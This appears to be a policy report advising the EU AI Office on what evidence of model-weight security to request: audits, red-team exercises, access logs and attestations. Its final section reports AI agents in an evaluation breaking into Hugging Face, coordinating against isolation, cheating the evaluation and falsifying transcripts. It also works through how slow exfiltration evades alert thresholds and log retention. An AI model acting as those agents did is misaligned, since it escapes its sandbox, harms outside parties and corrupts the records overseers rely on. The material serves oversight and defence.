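| AAL-2 | Months; internal documents, decision records, past incidents, staff from several teams | $1 million or more | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
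| AAL-3 | Several years; any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Tampered monitoring tools; compromised hardware suppliers | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several separate teams, unannounced inspections, tests of hardware | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Some of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and UL Solutions, and so might benefit from a larger market for audits. They also list what each level can miss, and this list is easier to trust because it goes against that interest.

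An assurance level measures confidence in an audit's findings, not the strength of a provider's security, so an AAL-4 audit could establish with near certainty that a provider has reached only RAND security level SL2. The assurance levels also deal mainly with the risk that a provider deceives its auditor. In a theft of weights, the intruder usually deceives both, so the provider may honestly but wrongly tell the auditor that nobody has broken in. Even an AAL-3 audit can miss a compromised hardware supplier, a route that states are better placed than most attackers to use.

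Few security firms will use AAL labels, but the Office can still place their reports on the scale. A report based on three weeks of interviews and policy reviews belongs near AAL-1, regardless of its title.

### What developers have published

Published outside reviews of developers mostly concern how models behave, not how companies protect them. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found comparatively little assessment of organisational practices. Some developers' reports on new models mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. The more advanced reviews included METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by models and an outside review of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss. Neither provides evidence about how well a developer protects its models from theft, and OpenAI had released the gpt-oss weights for anyone to download.

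Anthropic's February 2026 appendix on weight security lists ten controls, including second-person approval and limits on outgoing data. It describes an attempt to align the programme "broadly" with SOC 2 and ISO 27001, but names no outside security review. One may still have taken place, since Anthropic redacted part of the appendix and its May 2025 report on the same protections has a section headed "Audits". The Office could ask for every audit report underlying that section, and for any later ones.

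Outside reviewers have seen non-public Anthropic material and publicly disagreed with the company. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. The review concerned models that automate research, so it is not evidence about the security of model weights, but it suggests that a developer can give a reviewer confidential documents without controlling the reviewer's conclusions.

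A similar review could cover theft. In its scaling policy, Anthropic says it aims to submit Risk Reports to "credible, independent external parties". According to Anthropic's change log for the policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request such a review since April 2026 and must approve the reviewers. The trust had not requested one when The Next Web covered the August 2026 report in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

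In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic also announced plans for an independent review by METR of incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The review would examine how the models gained that access, so the Office should not accept it as evidence of how well the company keeps thieves out of its systems, although preventing both may depend on some of the same network controls.

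### Audits under Illinois law from 2028

An American state law will soon require audit reports that the Office can request. Illinois SB 315 requires large developers of frontier (the most advanced) models to hire an independent auditor every year to examine the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York have comparable laws but require no independent audit.

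The audits should cover the protection of weights. Developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists cybersecurity controls for unreleased weights among the framework's required contents. But each developer writes its own framework. As with the Security Goal, a developer could promise protection only against criminal groups and still pass the audit.

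The auditor receives all necessary materials but must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules, according to DLA Piper (2026). Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. This requirement gives auditors little guidance for now, because Brundage and colleagues found no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that auditors must have shown expertise in the safety of frontier models, though that expertise may not include much knowledge of espionage.

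Developers must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and send both to the Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The AI Office can use the redacted report to see which sections exist, then ask the provider for the unredacted report, the auditor's contract and the register of findings. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, developers must keep for five years the unredacted content of the transparency reports that accompany new models. Audit reports are separate documents and may not be covered, so the Office should ask promptly.

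Some evidence may exist before 2028, because a developer that expects a compulsory audit has good reason to commission a trial audit first. Further duties are less certain. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill that would have the US government license the organisations that audit large developers, and a Virginia law that orders a study of a similar scheme.

### Whether private auditors can judge defences against a state

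The main objection to private audits is that few auditors know what an intelligence service can do. RAND's largest class of state operation draws on expertise years ahead of public knowledge, and an auditor cannot look for a technique that only a few services have mastered. A firm that has spent years defending banks against criminals may not realise that it is missing such techniques.

The objection is weaker for routine state operations, because an auditor does not need to know which flaw a state has found. The auditor can assume the state has found one in any single product and work out the consequences. If the weights are protected by a login system, a network barrier, an approval program and encryption, the auditor treats each as broken in turn and checks whether the other three would still prevent the weights from being copied. If the login system also controls the approval program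 and the encryption keys, one flaw in it defeats three of the four layers. The auditor could find this dependency in the configuration files, without secret intelligence.

Classified knowledge matters more for deciding which assumptions are realistic. An agency may know that a foreign service has infiltrated a particular chip supplier or is trying to recruit the provider's staff. A private auditor could assume that every supplier and employee is hostile, but no company could operate that way, so someone has to decide which ones to trust.

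Budget also limits what an audit can find. At $1 million, an AAL-2 audit would cost a tenth of the maximum budget of an OC4 operation. The auditor saves effort because the provider gives it access, but a small team working for a few months will probably still find fewer attack routes than 100 attackers working for a year.

Brundage and colleagues think government involvement will likely be necessary at AAL-4, the top level of their scale, partly for access to national security information. They also expect that auditors at this level may need security clearances. They do not want governments to carry out most audits, because public agencies struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists, and because one institution would hold too much power over AI.

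An American agency could supply the missing knowledge, but the Office might never see its results. The agency might also conceal a flaw that it uses in its own operations. A European agency would be easier for the Office to work with, but the provider or the US government might refuse to let it inspect the most sensitive systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions audit teams with members from several jurisdictions, which would help if governments could agree on who may see what.

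In a more modest arrangement, an agency could tell a cleared auditor to treat a certain supplier as hostile, or to assume that the attacker already has an administrator's account. The auditor would then write an unclassified report on whether the weights stay protected under those assumptions. The Office could check the auditor's reasoning and ask for the records behind it, but it would have to trust that the agency had chosen the right assumptions.

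## Red-team findings

In a red-team exercise, authorised attackers try to exploit security flaws on a provider's live network. An auditor can infer that one flaw in a login system would expose a model's weights, but the exercise shows whether attackers can actually reach the weights and whether anyone notices them. "Red-teaming" can also mean tests unrelated to theft, so a provider's report may not contain the evidence the AI Office asked for.

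### Five kinds of test

| Test | What happens | What it can show about theft |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Software checks machines for known flaws and missing updates | Which known flaws were open that day on the scanned machines |
| Penetration test | People try to break into a particular system | Whether they could exploit flaws in that system |
| Bug bounty | Outsiders report flaws for a reward, usually in services open to the internet | Flaws at the outer edge, seldom in internal storage |
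| Red-team exercise | A team pursues a goal, such as copying a weight file, by any permitted route and without warning the defenders | Whether a whole attack works, and how long it goes unnoticed |
| Red-teaming of a model | Testers try to make the model give dangerous answers | Nothing |

Penetration tests and red-team exercises are the easiest kinds of evidence to confuse. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs test attacks on banks, explains that a penetration test often examines one system in isolation. It does not cover a targeted attack on an entire organisation, including its staff and procedures.

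The Code of Practice covers tests of the company and tests of the model separately. Appendix 4.5 calls for "frequent red-teaming" of network and physical access, while Appendix 3.3 deals with attempts to get round a model's safety measures. In *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, Booth and Woolslayer of HackerOne, which sells bug bounties and red-teaming, describe the Code's frequent red-teaming as a way of "uncovering model weaknesses". A provider that relied on their summary could send the Office a report on the wrong kind of test.

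The Office also receives far more detail about tests of models than about red-team attacks on the company. The Code requires a Model Report to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation, but nothing similar from those attacks. Signatories must attach available outside "security reviews", but the Code lists these separately from red-teaming, so a provider could argue that a red-team report is not one of them. The Office can avoid this argument by asking for every test, finished or abandoned, in which people tried to gain unauthorised access to systems that store or can reach the weights.

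### SILENTSHIELD

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, attacked a large federal agency in 2023 under a programme called SILENTSHIELD. Its team spent about five months imitating a nation-state attacker without warning the defenders, then three months helping them understand what they had missed.

The team first got into one part of the network through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months. It took full control of that part by capturing the password of an account that the agency used for vulnerability scans. It could not cross into the Windows network, so it sent phishing emails and got in through an employee's workstation. It then found a former employee's list of passwords on an open file share. Two of the passwords were for powerful accounts and had not been changed in more than eight years. The team eventually controlled the whole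 Windows network and reached a partner organisation through it.

The defenders did not detect the red team during the covert phase, although they had some of the evidence. Their security software had caught several of the team's tools, but staff did not always review the alerts. System administrators spent weeks investigating strange traffic without telling the security team, while CISA's testers watched the investigation and moved their tools. The testers later switched to less sophisticated methods to attract attention, and CISA eventually told the security team about the attack. The dwell time of five months is a minimum, since the defenders might have taken much longer to find the intruders on their own.

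A fault in one of the red team's tools sent 8 GB of traffic through the network in an afternoon, and the agency's monitoring did not flag it. At 8 GB a day, a thief could copy a terabyte of model weights in 125 days, which is less time than the covert phase lasted.

A test of one federal agency cannot show how often such attacks would succeed against AI developers, which may have newer systems and better monitoring. But CISA's explanation for the missed signs could apply to any company with its own red team. The defenders were used to catching internal testers with particular methods, and a new attacker with different methods avoided nearly all their detection rules. If a provider reports that it always catches its internal red team, the Office should ask when an outside team last tested its defenses.

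CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a second exercise, requested by a critical infrastructure organisation, in which the testers compromised a control panel for industrial equipment and a server that controls accounts across the network. The testers succeeded in both published exercises, but CISA presumably publishes the most instructive ones, so these two are not a fair sample.

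### Threat-led tests of banks

Financial supervisors have the most experience of using red-team results. In a threat-led test, testers imitate attackers who, according to current intelligence, pose a real threat to the company. British regulators have run such tests since 2014 under the CBEST scheme. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires them for selected financial companies, under rules that follow TIBER-EU, a framework of the European Central Bank (ECB).

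The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests. The testers most often imitated attackers such as highly capable states, organised criminals and malicious insiders. They used 469 tactics successfully, or about 36 per test. A single attack uses many tactics and may still fall short of its goal, so this count is not a success rate.

The weaknesses were mostly ordinary, such as weak passwords, passwords stored in spreadsheets, excessive permissions and helpdesks that did little to check callers' identities. Some firms had not properly separated their development systems from those that served customers. At an AI developer, the same weakness could let an intruder move from a research machine to the servers that run its models. Banks have faced these tests for more than a decade, so the Office should not assume that a younger company has solved these problems.

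### How supervisors come to trust the results

Under the DORA rules, a financial supervisor approves the scope, the intelligence report and the test plan before the test starts, and can object to the choice of testers. The testers report progress every week. They submit a report within four weeks of the end of the attack, and the defenders submit theirs within ten. Comparing the two reports shows which steps the defenders missed. Both sides then replay the attack together.

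Afterwards the authority can issue an attestation that the test met the requirements. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) also aims for authorities in different EU countries to recognise and rely on each other's test results, so that a bank does not have to repeat a test in each country.

The British scheme also guards against flattering results. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, regulators can obtain every draft as well as the final report. Testers must tell the regulator if they suspect the firm has excluded weak systems, warned its defenders or pressed for a positive outcome. They should also give an opinion on what they could have achieved with more time and resources. The Bank's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* explains that the regulator uses the results to form its own view of the firm's security and then supervises the repairs.

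The AI Office has no comparable role in a provider's tests. Article 91 lets it request documents afterwards, but not approve the scope or choose the testers. It has to check whether similar safeguards were in place by reading the testers' contract, emails about the scope, the list of people who knew about the test, and the draft reports. A provider that wants its next test to be more convincing could discuss the scope with the Office before testing begins.

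Providers may worry that a full report would show a thief how their network is laid out. The Bank of England has the same concern and asks firms to remove staff names, server names and internet addresses from reports before sending them. The AI Office could accept labels such as "storage server A" in place of real names, as long as it can still follow the attack from start to finish.

### What to request

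The ECB's templates for bank tests are a useful model. Its *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025) asks for the reasons each item was included in or excluded from the scope, the goals the testers reached and missed, and any detections. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025), which covers the testers' own report, also asks for the underlying causes of successful attacks. Both ask for any "leg-ups", or help the organisers gave testers who were stuck.

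| Item | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Rules of engagement, the agreed limits on what testers may do | Forbidden methods, who knew about the test, who could stop it |
| Scope and exclusions, with reasons | Weight storage, training clusters, cloud hosts, offices, staff |
| Starting access and leg-ups | Whether testers began outside, with an employee's account or as an administrator |
| Duration, staff and budget | Days of active attack, separate from planning and writing |
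| Goals | Whether testers tried to copy weights or a dummy file, and how large it was |
| Timeline of attack and detection | Each step, each alert, when a person first investigated, when the defenders stopped the attack |
| Fixes and retests | Date of each repair, who repeated the attack, whether they tried other routes |

The detection timeline should record alerts and responses separately. In SILENTSHIELD, a timeline that listed only alerts would have made the defenders look fairly successful.

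Retests should go beyond repeating the original attack. In SILENTSHIELD, defenders identified one of the red team's tools and wrote rules that found several similar tools, but the rules missed all six of the other systems the team used to control its tools. A provider could fix a finding in the same narrow way and truthfully report that the original attack no longer works.

### What a clean result is worth

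A clean report means the testers did not reach their goal. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance p of success, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the success rate were any higher, n failures in n attempts would be less than 5% likely.

| Independent attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
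|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 59 | about 5% |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but a lack of successful attacks does not by itself show that it is. Even after ten failed attempts, the risk may be serious if the attacker can keep trying. At a success rate of 26%, an attacker who makes three independent attempts has about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

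A provider will rarely have ten independent attempts to report. DORA requires at least three attack scenarios per test, but these usually involve the same testers, network and defenders, so they should not count as three independent attempts. The same applies to yearly tests by one testing company that uses the same methods each time. The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change testers between CBEST tests, partly to get a wider range of methods.

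The red team's starting access also affects what a clean result means. If an outsider has a 25% chance of getting into the network and then an 80% chance of reaching the weights, an exercise that starts outside will end clean 80% of the time, even though the weights have very little protection from anyone already inside. A few attempts from an ordinary employee's account would probably reveal this weakness.

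These figures apply only to attackers like the testers. Failed attempts by a small commercial team, however many, do not give a bound on an intelligence service's success rate.

### How testers differ from a state attacker

The smallest team that normally meets the DORA requirements is a manager and two testers. If all three work full-time for the minimum 12 weeks, they put in 36 person-weeks. RAND's OC4 operation, with 100 people for a year, puts in about 5,200, or 144 times as much.

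Cost figures are harder to find. BAUER GROUP's *RTS (EU) 2025/1190*, a set of company compliance notes, puts a typical DORA test at €150,000 to €500,000 but gives no basis for the estimate. If the estimate is roughly right, even an expensive test costs well under a tenth of the $10 million available for an OC4 operation.

Testers must also obey the law. The DORA rules forbid them to destroy equipment without authorisation, deliberately interrupt critical services or attack systems outside the agreed scope. CBEST tests may leave out physical attacks. A state attacker can bribe an engineer, break into a supplier or intercept the company's communications. It may also prefer to attack the systems that the provider excluded from the test.

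Comparing staff and money somewhat overstates the gap, because testers get help that a state would have to work for. A firm may tell them how its systems fit together or give them access when they get stuck. Organisers can also let testers start from the result of a step that the law forbids. For example, testers cannot bribe an engineer, but the provider can give them an engineer's account and laptop and see how far they get. CBEST uses similar arrangements to imitate malicious insiders. Staff integrity tests are needed to check whether an engineer would accept a bribe.

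If a provider claims that an exercise "simulated a nation-state attacker", the Office should ask which of the state's advantages the testers had. Copying a known group's tools and methods is much easier than matching its staff, time and freedom to break the law.

### What developers have disclosed

Public documents are an unreliable source on how well a provider's protections for model weights have performed in red-team exercises, because providers may omit such details. For example, it is unclear from Anthropic's partly redacted appendix of February 2026 whether an outside team has ever attacked the company's weight storage.

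Public statements about red-teaming can also refer to tests of models rather than of the systems that store their weights. Booth and Woolslayer name Anthropic among the developers that HackerOne supports in red-team exercises, but describe these exercises as a search for weaknesses in models, so their statement is not evidence that a red team has tried to steal Anthropic's weights. The Office should ask each developer for the date and scope of its last exercise against weight storage, and treat a public claim of "extensive red-teaming" as unsupported until it has the answer.

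### How AI shortens the life of a result

A red-team result loses value as the provider's systems change and attackers get better tools. About two weeks after CISA's red team broke into a web server, someone added code for exploiting the flaw it had used to a popular free attack toolkit, which made an attack that had taken some skill available to many more people.

AI is likely to speed this up. The Bank of England lists AI-driven automation among the techniques of highly capable attackers, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says in the same publication that AI has made phishing easier. In summer 2026, developers' models hacked into other companies during tests, which shows that some models can already carry out real intrusions.

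Cheaper attacks raise the risk even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. With a 5% chance per attempt, an attacker who can afford 10 independent attempts has a 40% chance of at least one success. If AI halves the cost, the same budget pays for 20 attempts and the chance rises to 64%. AI may also make each attempt more likely to succeed, for instance by finding flaws that human testers missed.

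Providers have unusually good information about how AI could help attackers. The Code requires signatories to assess whether their models could help with large-scale cyberattacks, including by finding flaws automatically, and to report the results to the Office. The Office can compare the dates of these assessments with the date of the provider's last red-team exercise. If a new model can find flaws that the provider's older models could not, a red-team exercise that found no flaws before the model's release is weaker evidence of security against attackers with similar tools.

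The Office should also ask which AI tools the testers used, and whether the models refused some tasks because of their safeguards. A provider could let its testers use its most capable internal model without those safeguards, under close supervision. Providers can also use AI defensively, to repeat known attacks much more often than a human team could.

The Code does not define "frequent" red-teaming. According to BAUER GROUP, DORA tests take place every three years. That interval is too long for a provider that regularly builds new clusters and releases stronger models. A provider should repeat a test after a major change to its weight storage, or when AI tools become clearly better at attacking networks. The six-monthly update of the Model Report is a natural time to check whether either has happened.

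### Why a successful attack is stronger evidence

A successful red-team attack can disprove a provider's claim that it can stop a state attacker. If three testers copy a dummy weight file in six weeks without anyone noticing, a state with 100 people and a year could probably have done so too. A failed attack doesn't prove the provider's claim, because a state may succeed where three testers fail.

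The Office still has to check what the testers achieved. If they began with an administrator's account, their success does not show that an outsider could have obtained one. If they copied a file of a few megabytes, limits on outgoing data might have stopped them from taking several terabytes of weights.

After a repair, an earlier successful attack may also no longer reflect the provider's current security. Deleting a forgotten list of passwords closes one route, but staff may keep other lists elsewhere. The Bank of England warns that quick fixes often leave such underlying weaknesses in place. The Office should therefore ask whether the provider fixed the reported fault and what it changed to prevent similar ones.

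The Office should not treat every successful test attack as proof that the provider broke the law, because that would give providers a reason to hire weaker testers and narrow the scope. CBEST supervisors concentrate on what the firm does about the weaknesses testers find, and the test is not pass/fail. Suppose testers reach a provider's weights in March, the provider rebuilds its storage, and in September a different team starts from the same point and fails to reach the weights. That provider has better evidence of its security than one with two clean reports from exercises that never came near the weights.

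## Access logs and other technical records

A red-team exercise shows only what a few testers achieved in a few weeks, so the AI Office needs the provider's routine records to find out whether anyone copied the weights during the rest of the year. Most of these are files that an administrator or a skilled intruder can edit. The Office should ask who could have changed each record and which independent record would reveal a missing entry.

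### The register of copies

The register of weights that the Code calls for is useful only if it lists each copy's location, owner, purpose, and dates of creation and deletion. Anyone who can edit the register can hide a copy, and an engineer might make a backup and forget to record it.

The Office can check the register against lists that the register's keepers do not control. A cloud host's bill is a good one, because it includes charges for unregistered storage. The provider can also scan its storage for the weights' hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that is the same for every exact copy. The scan will miss copies that have been encrypted or split into pieces, because both changes produce different hashes.

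A list for a single day also misses short-lived copies. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a spying campaign that Google's incident responders link to suspected Chinese groups. In at least two cases, the intruders copied whole virtual machines (software that behaves like a separate computer), which let them extract files such as password databases. They never switched the copies on, so the security software inside did not run. A log in the paper shows that the intruders deleted a copy less than half an hour after they began making it. The same method would work on a virtual machine that stores weights. The Office should therefore request the register's full history of changes, and the creation and deletion records from the system that manages the virtual machines.

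### The list of people and programs with access

Administrators of the login system control who can read the weights, and they can add an account and remove it within hours. The BRICKSTORM intruders similarly created a new administrator account, used it to install their hidden software, and deleted the account shortly afterwards. A list of accounts exported at the end of the month would not have included it.

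The Office should ask for every change to the access list during the period, taken from the storage system, because a policy document may name 30 people while the system grants access to a group that has grown to 70. The list should also include people with indirect access, such as those who can reset an authorised colleague's password, retrieve the encryption keys or add themselves to the group.

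The Office can check that the list is complete by comparing it with the log of who read the weights. If an account read them on 4 March but was not on the list that day, either the list is wrong or someone bypassed it.

### Read and copy logs

A read log records each time an account opens a weight file, along with the machine and the amount of data read. A copy log also records the destination. Most entries come from programs, because every server that runs the model must load the weights. Reads by people are rarer and easier to examine one by one, so a careful thief would rather use a program's account.

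If the log is on the same machine as the weights, whoever controls that machine can edit both. A common defence is to send each entry immediately to a separate system, where nobody can change or delete it before a set date. This helps only if different people run the two systems, so the Office should ask for the names of each system's administrators.

Numbering the log entries in sequence lets the Office detect deletions, but it needs a second source to find reads that the system never logged. For example, if network equipment recorded 40 terabytes leaving the storage servers in a week and the read log accounts for 31, the provider should explain the other nine. The Office can also check the logs against the last red-team exercise, since the testers' actions on known dates should appear there.

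Even a complete log identifies accounts rather than the people using them. Reviewers cannot use it to distinguish an engineer from a spy who has stolen the engineer's login, or to confirm that an authorised engineer had an honest reason to read a file.

### Outbound traffic and the half-megabit thief

Traffic records show how much data each machine sent out and to which address. The network team can alter them, and an intruder who controls a firewall may also be able to. The internet provider or cloud host usually bills for outgoing data and so keeps its own count, although a few gigabytes a day may not stand out in a large total. Neither record shows data that someone carries out of the building on a disk.

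Providers often point to a cap on the speed of outgoing data. A cap forces a thief to work slowly, but a state attacker may have plenty of time. A terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, and 180 days have 15,552,000 seconds, so the speed needed to take a terabyte in that time is:

8 × 10^12 ÷ 15,552,000 ≈ 514,000 bits per second, or about 0.5 megabits per second.

This thief needs about half a megabit a second, less than most video calls use. RAND's example of a cap, one megabyte (eight megabits) a second, is about 16 times that rate.

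The cap is still useful because a theft that would have taken minutes or hours takes days, which gives defenders time to react if something alerts them. At 0.5 megabits per second, the thief sends about 5.6 GB a day, and whether that triggers an alert depends on the threshold.

| Alert threshold | Time to take one terabyte while staying just below it |
|---|---|
| 100 GB a day | 10 days |
| 10 GB a day | 100 days |
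| 5 GB a day | 200 days |
| 1 GB a day | 1,000 days |

The times in the table are for a threshold on total outgoing data. If the limit is 10 GB a day for each destination, a thief who uses ten destinations needs only 10 days. A thief can also shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, which makes the stolen model slightly worse but can halve the time.

On a network where engineers regularly send large files, a very low threshold would produce so many false alarms that staff would stop reading them. Such a threshold is more realistic for the servers that store weights, which seldom need to send much to the outside world. The provider can also add up what each machine sends over a year, which exposes a slow theft that stays below every daily limit. The Office should request the cap, the threshold, what the threshold counts, and all the alerts it has produced.

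### Intrusion alerts

The security team decides which events trigger an alert and can switch off a rule that produces too many alerts. An intruder who controls a machine may be able to stop its security software. The Office should therefore ask for the history of these rules and a record of when any machine stopped reporting.

The AI Office should also compare the machines that send alerts with an inventory of everything on the network. According to Yoder and colleagues, the BRICKSTORM intruders preferred network appliances, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, that cannot run ordinary security software. Companies often keep poor inventories of these devices and leave them out of central logging. A provider could truthfully report that 98% of its machines are covered even if the other 2% include the gateway an intruder used to get in.

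Alerts are also of little use if nobody responds to them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. For each alert about weight storage, the provider should state who examined it, when, and what they concluded.

### Retention and dwell time

All these logs eventually expire. Suppose a provider deletes its logs after 180 days, and a spy remains in its network for 393 days, the average dwell time Yoder and colleagues give for the BRICKSTORM intrusions. When the provider discovers the spy on day 393, its oldest log entries date from day 213, so it has lost the record of more than half the intrusion, including how the spy got in. Google's investigators had this problem in many of their cases.

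A thief who copies the weights at half a megabit per second could leave no trace in the surviving logs. If the copying starts on day 30 and takes 180 days, it ends on day 210, three days before the oldest surviving entry. The provider could then truthfully say that its logs show no theft of the weights.

The 393-day figure is an average for one unusually stealthy campaign. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median dwell time of 122 days for the espionage cases that the same company, Mandiant, investigated in 2025, and 14 days for all intrusions. Logs kept for 180 days would therefore cover the whole intrusion in more than half of the espionage cases. But a leading AI developer should expect patient attackers more than most companies do, and neither median includes undiscovered intrusions. Kutscher advises companies to keep logs for well over the usual 90 days.

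Some intrusions last longer than the 393-day average, so two years seems a reasonable minimum for keeping logs of reads, access changes and alerts on weight storage. These logs take up little space compared with the weights. Full recordings of network traffic are much larger, so a provider can reasonably delete them sooner and keep daily totals.

Neither the AI Act nor the Code clearly sets a retention period for security logs, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the Commission five years to impose a fine. That period runs from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it ends. A provider that deletes its logs after six months may therefore have no evidence to defend itself with in the third year.

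The provider may also have fewer log entries than its stated policy implies, since some systems overwrite old entries when their storage fills up. The Office should ask for the date of the oldest surviving entry in each log.

### What Microsoft could not find out about Storm-0558

Microsoft's investigation of the 2023 Storm-0558 intrusion shows what happens when logs are missing. Storm-0558 used a stolen signing key to create login tokens that Microsoft's email service accepted as genuine. The group then read the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

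The State Department, a Microsoft customer, was the first to notice the intrusion. It had written its own alert rule for a log of mailbox access, which Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. The rule had produced false alarms before, but in June 2023 staff investigated the alert and called Microsoft. Ten days later, Microsoft discovered that the tokens came from a key it had issued in 2016.

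Microsoft then drew up 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen, ranging from theft by an insider to an attack using a quantum computer. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the official American inquiry, found that Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key, and lacked the logs to find out. Microsoft had given 15 May as the start of the email theft, but it normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, and the board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier.

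Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) said that a system crash in 2021 had left the key in a file that an intruder could reach. Microsoft called this the most probable way the intruder got the key, but admitted that it had no logs of the theft because of its retention policies. In March 2024 it added a correction saying that it had not found any such file containing the key. According to the board, Microsoft had realised soon after publication that the account was inaccurate.

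The Office may receive similar accounts from AI developers. It should ask the provider to mark each step in an incident report as recorded or inferred, and to name the log that supports each recorded step. The Cyber Safety Review Board considered the loss of a key far more serious when the company does not know how it happened, because the company then cannot know whether it has fixed the weakness. The same applies to a provider that does not know how its model weights were stolen.

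Copying terabytes of weights out of a network leaves more traces than stealing a signing key, which is small enough to leave without visibly affecting traffic. But a forged login would look as ordinary in a log of weight access as it did in the email logs. The board describes a defence used at Google, which records each credential it issues. A provider that does this can check the credential behind every read of the weights against its records, and a forged one will have no match.

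### Signed reports from confidential computing

In 2025 Microsoft moved the signing of these tokens into virtual machines protected by confidential computing, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025). With confidential computing, the processor keeps data encrypted in memory and shields it from other software on the machine, including the administrator's. The Code recommends this technology for model weights "as appropriate".

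The processor can also produce a signed report, known as an attestation, in four steps:

1. A checking server sends the machine a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
2. The processor calculates a hash of the software that it has loaded into the protected area.
3. It signs the hash and the random number with a key that belongs to that chip.
4. The checking server verifies the signature through the chip maker's certificates and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

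The provider's administrators cannot normally forge this attestation report, so it is stronger evidence than a log. The chip maker might be able to forge it, and so could anyone who extracts a chip's key. The report shows only which software was running, so it would still be valid if a thief used a function in the approved software to export the weights.

The main way attestation records can be incomplete is if weights were decrypted on a machine that produced no report. A provider can largely prevent this by storing the decryption key on a separate server that releases it only after a valid attestation. The Office can then compare the log of released keys with the register of copies. It should also ask about emergency procedures that release a key without a report.

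In 2025 academic researchers demonstrated several physical attacks on confidential computing. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and read or manipulated the encrypted data passing between them. In some attacks they extracted the keys that sign attestations, so they could have produced a genuine-looking attestation for a machine with no protection. A state attacker could easily afford the equipment. Chip makers generally treat physical attacks of this kind as outside the technology's scope.

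Attestation is still useful because these attacks require physical access to a server, which most hackers never get. But an intelligence service could recruit a technician or tamper with a server during delivery. The Office should therefore read attestations together with the data centre's entry records, repair records and delivery history. It should also ask whether the checking server accepts any genuine chip of the right type or only chips that the provider has listed as its own. If it accepts any genuine chip, a key extracted from a second-hand server could be enough to fake a report.

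### Reconstructing the July 2026 incident

The best recent public test of an AI developer's records came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data sets. The incident did not involve stolen weights. Hugging Face and outside investigators then tried to work out what had happened.

Hugging Face says it recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions between 9 and 13 July, with start and end times to the minute (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). It found them in logs on a code sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) that the attacker had used. The count excludes any actions the company could not recover.

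OpenAI gave three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, access to its records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. They established that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, shared an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers could also trace which agents started the board, which ones handed out tasks and how the attack grew out of earlier attempts to cheat on the evaluation.

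The records also had gaps and errors:

- A small part of the agents' communication and activity was missing from the data.
- The researchers had to reconstruct timestamps, which may be slightly wrong.
- In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified some entries, for instance by running a different command from the one the transcript showed. All the falsification they saw was small in scale.
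- They could not explain why many agents stopped early on 12 July.
- There was too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

The false entries matter most for logs of access to model weights. An agent could influence its own transcript, just as an administrator can influence a log on a machine they control. A record made by the machine that ran the command would have been harder to falsify and could have shown where the transcript was false.

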